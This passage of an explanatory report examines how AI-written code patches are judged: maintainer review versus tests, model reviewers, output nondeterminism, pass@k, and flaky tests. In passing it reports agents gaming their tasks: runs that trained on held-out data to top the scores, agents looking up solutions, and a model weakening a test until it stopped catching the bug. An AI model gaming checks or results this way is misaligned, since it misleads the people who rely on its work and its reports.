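When the researchers loosened the standard to count every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

Maintainers rejected patches because they didn't fix the issue properly, broke other code, or were poorly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. How common each reason was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Claude models.

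The study also asked whether the gap was growing. Scores from the tests rose faster than scores from the maintainers, but this result depends heavily on which patches are in the sample:

| Patches included | Test score minus maintainers' score | Extra rise in test score per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 points | 9.6 points (standard error 5.5) |
| All, without the adjustment | 34.9 points | 15.5 points (4.6) |
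| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 points | 4.1 points (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 points | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 points | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 points | 23.7 points (10.5) |

The middle column is positive in every row, so the evidence for the gap is fairly strong. The trend in the last column changes sign for scikit-learn, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

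The review conditions differed from ordinary work. The projects' automatic checks didn't work on such old versions of the code, so maintainers couldn't run the tests or the formatting checks. The researchers told them that the patches had passed tests. They also told them not to mind if a patch came without its own tests, which helped the models. But the models had only one attempt, while a person who submits a patch can usually revise it after getting comments. Given that chance, a model could probably have fixed many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. It also used only one agent setup and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24.2 points may not apply to current agents.

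### An earlier study and a later benchmark

The 2025 study was much smaller. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Its patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that all of them needed more work before the projects could merge them.

Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests. The four that had passed still had plenty wrong with them:

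- One didn't implement the main function correctly.
- All four lacked adequate tests.
- Three had missing or substandard documentation.
- Three had formatting or similar errors.
- Two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed. The original maintainers took 1.3 hours on average to do these tasks from scratch, so even the flawed patches might have saved some time. But the estimates are rough and come from people who don't maintain the projects.

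The two studies are not comparable enough to show progress from none to half. The human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second. The first study also counted missing tests and documentation against a patch.

No published study seems to have repeated the 2026 review with newer models. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed the faults that would make them reject a patch and the lesser faults that would only lower its score. Tests, scripts and language models are used to check patches for these faults, and a patch with any fault serious enough for rejection scores zero.

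Lu and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. They don't give a tests-only score for the same patches, so readers can't calculate a gap to compare with the 24.2 points. Cognition also sells a coding agent and chose the tasks to be difficult. It has since revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version that gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution, and says Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

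Maintainers' accounts of recent AI patches are mixed. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, now involve AI. De Icaza writes that the early fixes covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that those from the last year have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Lamb, writing less than two weeks later about a different project, is much less satisfied.

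### When maintainers get it wrong

The 68% shows that a maintainer's refusal doesn't prove a patch is bad. Some of the 15 refused human patches may have fallen short of standards that the projects have raised since, and in other cases the reviewer may have had different tastes from the person who merged the patch. The study can't separate these explanations or show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch, because the two from scikit-learn divided the patches between them.

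The 68% may also be too high. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer could have recognised one and accepted it for that reason. If the maintainers would have accepted only 60% of them without recognising any, a model with a raw score of 34% would get an adjusted score of 57% instead of 50%.

The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers refuse, but it doesn't correct for bad patches that they accept. Suppose that a share *t* of a model's patches are good, and that maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and a share *f* of the bad ones. They will then accept this share of all the patches:

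0.68*t* + *f*(1 − *t*)

If maintainers accept 34% of patches overall and never accept a bad one (*f* = 0), then *t* is 50%, as in METR's example. If the overall rate is still 34% but they accept one in ten bad patches, *t* falls to about 41%. The study didn't measure *f* because nobody had an independent way to tell which patches were bad.

*Merged, Not Measured* gives some idea of how bad patches get through review. Besides the nine merged fixes that brought no significant speed-up, it found that 14 of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. In one pull request to the scheduling program Cal.com, an agent reported that its fix had cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at it, and one merged it after 1.1 hours. The fix may well have worked, but no one reported measuring the speed again, and the maintainers seem to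 have relied on the agent's figures.

Maintainers also judge patches partly by the track record of the agent that wrote them. In the same study, projects merged between 31% and 37% of the fixes from agents with little or no record of success there, and 70% from agents with a good record. The researchers found little in the fixes themselves to explain the difference, although merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed. Trusting an agent that has done well before is reasonable, but it means two identical patches might get different verdicts.

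*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 people were less willing if AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The question about AI always came second and mentioned extra human explanation, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, the answers suggest that hiding the author's identity, as METR did, matters.

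Outside such studies, researchers often know only that a maintainer closed a pull request, which is poor evidence that the patch was wrong. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 61% of the rejected performance fixes had no stated reason for rejection. When the researchers reran 23 rejected fixes whose authors had reported a speed-up, six of the speed-ups were real. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Maintainers had closed most of them without comment, and sometimes gave no reason except that the code looked AI-generated.

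Many maintainers have too little time to review more carefully. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb observes that writing a pull request with an agent now takes much less effort than reviewing one. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Neither Lamb nor Zorz measures how tiredness affects reviewers' verdicts. METR paid its reviewers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, so they were probably more careful than a maintainer with 500 pull requests waiting.

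### Two estimates of how often the tests are unfair

METR's maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, mostly tests that could reject a correct solution.

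Most of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI and METR chose their cases. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had trouble solving even with many attempts, which are more likely than most to have unfair tests. METR's models had one attempt at each task, so more of their failures were probably ordinary mistakes. The 27 issues also came from only three projects, and they weren't a random sample of those projects' issues, since the reviews took place during a trial run and a later check.

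Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. If a task's tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, OpenAI counts the task as flawed. But if a model's patch for that task also has real faults, the maintainer will refuse it and the failing test result will seem right. Maintainers also refuse some good patches, as the 68% shows, and if an unfair test had failed one of those patches, the refusal would hide the unfairness.

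One case in 27 is very little evidence. Even if the 27 had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. That range includes OpenAI's minimum for the whole benchmark, 16.4% of tasks, although that figure measures something slightly different.

This matters for the 24.2-point gap because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The average model failed about 42% of the tasks, so if maintainers would accept one in ten of those failed patches, its raw score from the maintainers would rise by about four points and its adjusted score by about six. The gap would shrink to around 18 points, so unfair tests at that rate would not explain most of the original gap.

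A better estimate would need a random sample of failed patches and a judge who could tell a wrong patch from an unfair test. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The model sees the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, but not whether the patch passed. It is told to accept a patch that fixes the issue as described, even if the patch would fail the tests over a detail such as the wording of an error message, and in that case to report that the tests are too specific.

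### Models that read code without running it

People need time to read a patch, and running one requires installing the right libraries first. A model that could judge a patch just by reading it would avoid both. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested this at Meta. They gave a model two patches for the same bug and asked whether both would get the same results from the project's tests. The model could search and read the project's files, including the tests, but couldn't run the project's code, only small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

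Left to themselves, models tend to guess what a function does from its name. Ugare and Chandra therefore gave the model a form to fill in:

1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, follow the code step by step and predict whether it passes with each patch.
3. If the results differ, name a test that shows the difference and the code responsible.
4. Conclude whether the two patches are equivalent.

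They call this semi-formal reasoning, because it is organised like a proof but written in ordinary language. No verifier checks the steps.

One pair of patches was meant to make Django print years before 1000 with two digits, so that the year 476 becomes "76". The first patch used `format`, and the second used a different method. Python has a built-in `format` function that would have given the right answer, and without the form the model concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the form, it searched for the definition and found that this file has its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch would stop with an error.

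On 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra chose for their difficulty, the form raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, though the model took nearly three times as many steps. With the form, it judged 93.0% of equivalent pairs correctly, but only 82.9% of different ones. Mistakes on different pairs are more worrying for anyone checking a fix, because calling a bad patch equivalent to a good one means accepting a bad fix.

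In a more practical task, they also had the model compare each of 200 patches with the reference patch. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro had written all 200, of which 100 had passed the tests and 100 had failed.

| How the patches were compared | Agreement with the real test results |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the text, with no model | 73% |
| Opus 4.5, shown the issue and both patches | 86.0% |
| Opus 4.5, also shown the full files | 87.5% |
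| Opus 4.5, exploring the project freely | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5, exploring the project with the form | 93.0% |

The 73% is generous, because Ugare and Chandra set the similarity cut-off to suit these same patches. The model's remaining 14 errors had three main causes. Sometimes it didn't follow the code all the way through, despite instructions to do so. Sometimes it guessed what an outside library did because it couldn't see the source. Sometimes it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it wouldn't change the test results.

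At 93% accuracy, the method could be useful for training models, where running millions of tests takes a lot of compute. But it needs the reference patch and the developers' tests, so it can't check a fix for an open issue.

The 93% also measures agreement with the tests, and maintainers often disagree with the tests. A model that predicted test results perfectly would have accepted all 265 passing patches in METR's study, while the maintainers accepted only about 40% of them, or 58% after the adjustment. It would also have accepted the Seaborn patch that mishandled missing data, and rejected any Pylint patch without a function called `get_annotation`. Two patches can also be equivalent by Ugare and Chandra's definition even if one is unreadable.

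*MathlibPR* (2026) tested models on maintainers' decisions. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics in the proof language Lean, and its maintainers refuse many contributions that Lean accepts. The models had to say which pull requests were ready to merge, from a set that all built without errors. The best model without agent tools had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ready and unready pull requests) of 36.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models sometimes failed to return a verdict in the required form, which explains part of the low score, but they also had particular trouble recognising pull requests that weren't ready.

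Models judge patches better when they are told what to look for. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) compared model judges with the consensus of three technical annotators on 750 verdicts about patches to company software. A model that searched the project by itself agreed with the annotators 78.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.2% when the judge was given explicit requirements, had to point to the relevant code and answered a checklist. The verdicts were about whether a patch covered its requirements, so a model could agree with all of them and still approve code that a maintainer would not want to maintain.

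A model reviewing a patch for an open issue has only the issue, the patch and the project. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of three Claude models under these conditions. Unlike Meta's verifier, these models could write and run their own tests. They reviewed 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Shen and colleagues considered 55 wrong, mainly because they failed the stricter tests from SWE-ABS. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much it thinks and checks.

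| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. Reviews were still useful, since one by Opus 5.5 at high effort cost only about 12 cents. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, its reviews would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. The low rejection rates for correct patches aren't comparable with METR's 68%, because the models were instructed not to reject patches for style.

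Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5, one of the three models they were testing, check whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test looked for. It judged that the issue didn't require it for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong. Two of the three authors work for a company whose software has a model review every change, although their results are unfavourable to that approach.

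Opus 5.5 also remembered many of the official fixes. A model that checked Opus 5.5's reasoning found that 107 of the 270 reviews relied on or cited a remembered fix. In those reviews, Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. Remembering the official fix may have led it to accept patches that only resembled that fix, or the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge.

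## One model, many different fixes

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, judges one patch at a time. If the same agent worked on the same issue again, it would probably write a different patch, which might be wrong even if the first was right. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model usually chooses words partly at random. Patches can still vary with the randomness turned off.

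### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one.

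A single different token can change an agent's whole approach, because the model generates each token based on everything it has written so far. On Grosse's username bug, one run might start by searching Django for the faulty pattern and find both validators, while another might open the first validator, fix it and stop.

Even at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable, the same request often produces different text because of rounding. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

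On a busy server, that order depends on other people's requests. The server processes several requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the batch holds one request, the chip may split the sum between two processors and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If it holds four, each processor can take a whole request and add its numbers from left to right. The two totals may differ in their last digits.

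These rounding differences usually don't change the text. But if the two leading tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then change too. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't prevent this, because the seed doesn't affect the rounding.

### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

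The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work doesn't fully explain the variation, though many people had blamed it. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a graphics chip repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The server's calculations are repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a user can't control who else is using the server. The lab therefore rewrote the numerical routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

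The repair made the server slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard routines and 55 seconds with the new ones, or 42 seconds after the researchers improved one of the new routines. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a bigger model, where one generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines and 88.4 with ones that ignore batch size. Their own method took 32.6 milliseconds. It keeps most of the standard routines and fills up each batch with dummy requests so that the batch size stays constant during generation.

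One request that needs repeatable output can slow down all the others on the same server. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed repeatable output. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use repeatable output for debugging and verification.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of identical output also covers only runs on the same hardware with the same software versions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes another source of variation, which affects even requests that a server handles one at a time. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it later, which changes how many tokens they process at once.

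### The same agent, ten times over

An agent takes many steps to fix a bug, so its runs have many chances to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified. The study combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, one of them zero, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

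The highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the lowest, depending on the combination. The model DeepSWE-preview, for instance, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with one of the agent programs at its usual temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% with one agent program and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other, but barely changed the average for another model, Devstral-2.

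Two runs of DeepSWE-preview on the same task diverged early, typically by the fifth token at the usual temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example involving Django's paginator, which splits a long list into pages. The task was to let programmers loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole folder. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file, but the second found the right place and fixed the bug.

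This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two agents, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Each agent then needs about this many runs of the whole benchmark:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* ÷ *Δ*)²

Here *Δ* is the difference they want to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of an agent's scores, a measure of how much they vary between runs. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of two points therefore takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. With 500 tasks per run, the one-point comparison needs 36,000 attempts at fixing bugs across the two agents.

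By that standard, one run of each system couldn't show that VisualRepair is better than GUIRepair, since it led by ten tasks out of 517, or 1.9 points, with the same model. The standard deviation may differ for those systems and for current models, which are much stronger than the three Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

### At least one success, or all of them

An average score also hides how consistent an agent is on each bug. An agent that scores 60% might fix the same 60% of bugs every time, or it might have a 60% chance on every bug. Two other measures help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has tried a task *m* times and succeeded *c* times, researchers estimate them like this:

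pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Researchers average the results over all the tasks in a benchmark.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in six of ten runs. Its pass@1 is its success rate, 60%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because only four runs failed, so any five runs include at least one success. Its pass^5 is about 2.4%, because all five runs succeed in just six of the 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten.

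Ten runs of one task give only a rough estimate of the agent's chance of success per attempt. If that chance were exactly 60%, five new attempts would include at least one success 99% of the time and would all succeed 7.8% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks makes the estimates much more reliable.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented bug, fixed in 6 of 10 runs | 60% | 100% | 2.4% |
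| Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Devstral-2's success rate is close to the one for the invented bug, but its results are much more consistent. In five attempts at each task, it would fix about 49% of the tasks every time, about 24% never, and the remaining 27% only some of the time. DeepSWE-preview is less consistent, with mixed results on about 37% of the tasks.

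The same thing happens in company software. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, an agent attempted the same 43 changes three times, and its overall scores were nearly the same each time (66.7, 65.4 and 65.4). Yet it met 68.4% of the individual requirements in at least one run and only 33.2% in all three. The judge's scores varied far less when it scored the same patches three times than when it scored new patches, so most of the variation came from the patches.

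A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded. A team that merges an agent's first patch without checking it can expect a success rate equal to pass@1.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

Tests record only whether a patch passes, so they can't show how much the quality of an agent's work varies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) uses a task with a finer score, though the task isn't a bug fix. An agent edits a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, to improve its predictions. The score is the chance that the edited program rates a late flight as more likely to leave late than a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

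The researchers paired three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. After they excluded runs that had broken the rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was larger, at 0.0107.

A team that tried two agents a few times each could therefore easily choose the worse one. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling apart the two agents that differed most on a given model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers come from one task, and results on other tasks could vary more or less.

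### A verdict covers one patch

Because the patches vary, approval of one doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose a maintainer approves an agent's patch, but later changes to the project conflict with it, so someone asks the agent to redo the fix. The agent may take a different approach, so the new patch needs its own tests and review. The model's record on similar bugs shows only how likely the new patch is to be right.

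Teams would still need to check patches even if the model's output were repeatable. Repeatability would let a team produce the same patch again, right or wrong, but a small change to the prompt could still lead to a different one. A team that only wants to keep an approved patch can save the file.

Patches that pass the same tests can still differ in how much computation they use. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, had four models fix 339 issues from two benchmarks. For 262 of the issues (77%), at least two different patches passed the tests, counting the developers' own. They counted the processor instructions that each patched program used to run the test for the bug, and the counts differed significantly between patches for 42% of those 262 issues. In one case, two of three approaches brought back a slow-loading library that the developers had deliberately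 removed.

Those patches came from the developers and different models, so the study doesn't show how often one model's own patches differ in this way. Still, its results show that knowing one patch passes is little help in judging how fast another runs.

### Trying until something passes

Variation can also be useful. If an agent fixes a bug in only one run in 20, a team can run it many times, test each patch and keep one that passes. How well this works depends on how often wrong patches pass the tests.

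Suppose that a check accepts 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. If a share *p* of the candidates are correct, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)).

For 400 candidates, the formula gives these results:

| Correct candidates | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
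| 120 of 400 (30%) | 114 | 56 | 67% |
| 20 of 400 (5%) | 19 | 76 | 20% |

As in the earlier example of a weaker agent, only the mix of patches has changed, not the check.

More attempts don't improve that 20%. They only make it likelier that some patch will pass. If a team stops at the first patch that passes, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, these are the possible outcomes:

| Attempts allowed | Team keeps a correct patch | Team keeps a wrong patch | Nothing passes |
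|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% | Less than 1% |

A team that gives the agent one attempt usually learns that it has failed. After 20 attempts, the team almost always has a patch that passes the check, but four times out of five that patch is wrong. A stricter check would help far more than extra attempts. If the check accepted only 2% of wrong patches, 71% of accepted patches would be correct.

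These calculations treat every wrong patch as equally likely to go undetected. But an agent may make the same mistake repeatedly, and a test that misses it once will probably miss it every time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this limits what a weak model can achieve by retrying. In the example, the limit is 20%. Even without any tests, a stronger model that fixed the bug in 25% of its first attempts would do better than the weaker one with unlimited attempts.

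They also found that patches accepted after many attempts deserve more suspicion. Models solve easy tasks early, so the tasks that still need attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a team's bugs are like the first row of the 400-candidate table and half are like the second. About 50% of the patches that pass on the first attempt would be correct, compared with only about 26% of those that pass on the tenth attempt after nine failures. A reviewer who sees only the final patch can't tell whether it passed on an early or late attempt, so it would help if agents reported how many earlier candidates had failed.

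To find out when to stop generating new attempts, Stroebl and colleagues had models write up to 200 solutions to each HumanEval exercise. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of those were wrong. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if extra attempts were free. The models are old and the exercises are short, so the exact number may not apply to current agents.

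### An older search with the same problem

Researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote patches. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two repair programs, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the bugs that GenProg had attempted. Both programs generate many small edits and test the most promising ones first. Prophet ranks the edits using patterns learned from human patches.

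Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the bugs there were none in any of the sets, and no bug had more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common, typically hundreds or more per bug. The exception was PHP, where the programs typically found only tens of passing patches per bug. PHP had 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other project.

Long and Rinard then let the programs consider more places to edit and more kinds of edit. The standard version of Prophet had a correct patch among its candidates for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The largest version had a correct candidate for 24 bugs, but a correct patch passed first for only six. A wrong patch passed first for 11 of the others, and for the remaining seven Prophet found no patch that passed within the 12-hour limit.

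Wu and colleagues caution that these ratios apply only to the older programs. A modern model's candidates are much more likely to be correct than Prophet's small edits were. Still, a model that writes more patches is also more likely to write a wrong one that passes.

### Choosing among the patches

A team can collect several passing patches and compare them instead of keeping the first. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took the best of three attempts by the same pairing, and the median score rose from 0.7412 to 0.7493. The improvement was only about a quarter as large on flights from a later year.

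Ten of the 312 runs had to be excluded before choosing a program by score, because they had used data in ways the task prohibited, for instance by training on the flights set aside for checking the program. Those ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so picking the best score would have meant picking a program that broke the rules. Among the remaining runs, choosing by score was safe because the scores that the agents could see ranked the programs almost exactly as the hidden flights did, but few bug fixes come with such a reliable score.

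Another approach is to look for agreement among the patches. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, collected patches for SWE-bench Verified from six systems. Judged by the benchmark's tests, the best system had fixed 396 of the 500 bugs, and the six together had fixed 443. Reaching 443 by choosing among the patches would require knowing which ones pass the hidden tests. Their tool instead looks for edits that several patches share and builds its own patch from them. It fixed 426 bugs without running any tests.

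In one case, all six patches failed. Django was starting a database program without the settings it should have inherited, and the fix needed changes in two places. Three patches contained the right change for one place, and the other three contained the right change for the other. The tool combined the two changes into a patch that passed.

Agreement is weaker evidence when all the patches come from one model, since the runs may repeat the same mistake. If most runs fixed only Django's ASCII username validator, the tool would probably favour that incomplete fix.

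## Checks that give different verdicts on the same fix

Running the same check again on a saved, approved patch can produce a different verdict. A test's result may depend on the clock, the speed of the machine or which of two operations finishes first. A model that reviews patches may accept a patch once and reject it the next time. Some programs call a language model, so their output varies even when the program and the test stay the same.

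### Clocks, races and downloads

Programmers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail on the same code. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, collected 1,115 flaky tests from Java projects and sorted them into four types:

- Some depend on the order in which the tests run, usually because an earlier test changed data that they share.
- Some depend on timing.
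- Some assume things that the programming language doesn't promise, such as that a collection will always list its items in the same order.
- Some leave data behind and fail if they run twice without a reset.

One of the timing-dependent tests comes from Apache Commons Collections, a Java library. The test saves an empty list of settings in two ways and checks that the results are identical. Each result includes the current time to the nearest second, so the test passes only if both saves happen in the same second. It will fail about once in 1,000 runs if the saves are a thousandth of a second apart, and about once in 10 if a busy machine takes a tenth of a second between them. Rafi and colleagues made it fail every time by adding a two-second pause. The developers fixed the test by comparing only the first line and the number of lines.

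A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a test at Uber that checks whether a piece of code calls a function named `UpdateInfo`. The code makes that call in the background, so on a heavily loaded server the test can end before the call happens. The right repair is to make the test wait for the call. But when a model was given the test without the code it checks, it changed the test to accept either one call or none. This stopped the false failures, but the test could no longer detect code that never called `UpdateInfo`, which was the bug it was meant to catch.

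Network access can also affect the verdict. Some Go projects download libraries while their tests run, and SWE-bench Pro's harness has an option that blocks all network access. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found a task where even the developers' own fix failed every run with this option on. When they gave the harness a stored copy of only the libraries that the developers' fix needed, six of 15 previously accepted patches failed. All six passed again once the researchers added the libraries that those patches used. They had picked tasks where this problem was likely, so six in 15 isn't a typical rate. But the result shows that a harness can accept the developers' fix every time and still reject other working patches because of its setup.

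### How small failure rates add up

A test that fails falsely once in 1,000 runs may seem harmless. But if a project has 1,000 such tests and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails falsely in a given run is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most runs would therefore report a failure even if the patch were perfect. The typical SWE-bench task has only 52 tests, so at the same failure rate the harness would reject about 5% of correct patches. Real failures often aren't independent, because one slow machine can make many tests fail together. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer runs. Flaky failures caused 3.5% of Google's continuous-integration runs to fail, according to company figures cited in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026).

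The opposite problem arises when the bug is intermittent. Suppose a program crashes in 10% of runs and a patch has no effect on the crash. A check that runs the crash reproducer ten times, as Le and colleagues did, has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of producing no crashes and accepting the useless patch. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

| How often the unfixed program crashes | Chance of ten clean runs without a fix | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
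|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% of runs | 35% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 99% | 2,995 |

For rare crashes, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the crash rate. A team first has to measure how often the old version crashes, on the same machine and under the same load. Even then, a patch that only slows one part of the program may make a race condition rarer without removing it.

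As with other checks, the share of accepted patches that are useless also depends on how many of the tested patches were useless. If bugs cause a crash in 10% of runs, and half of the patches for them do nothing while the rest work, about 26% of the patches that survive ten runs will be useless, compared with about 4.5% of those that survive 29.

### Rerunning until something passes

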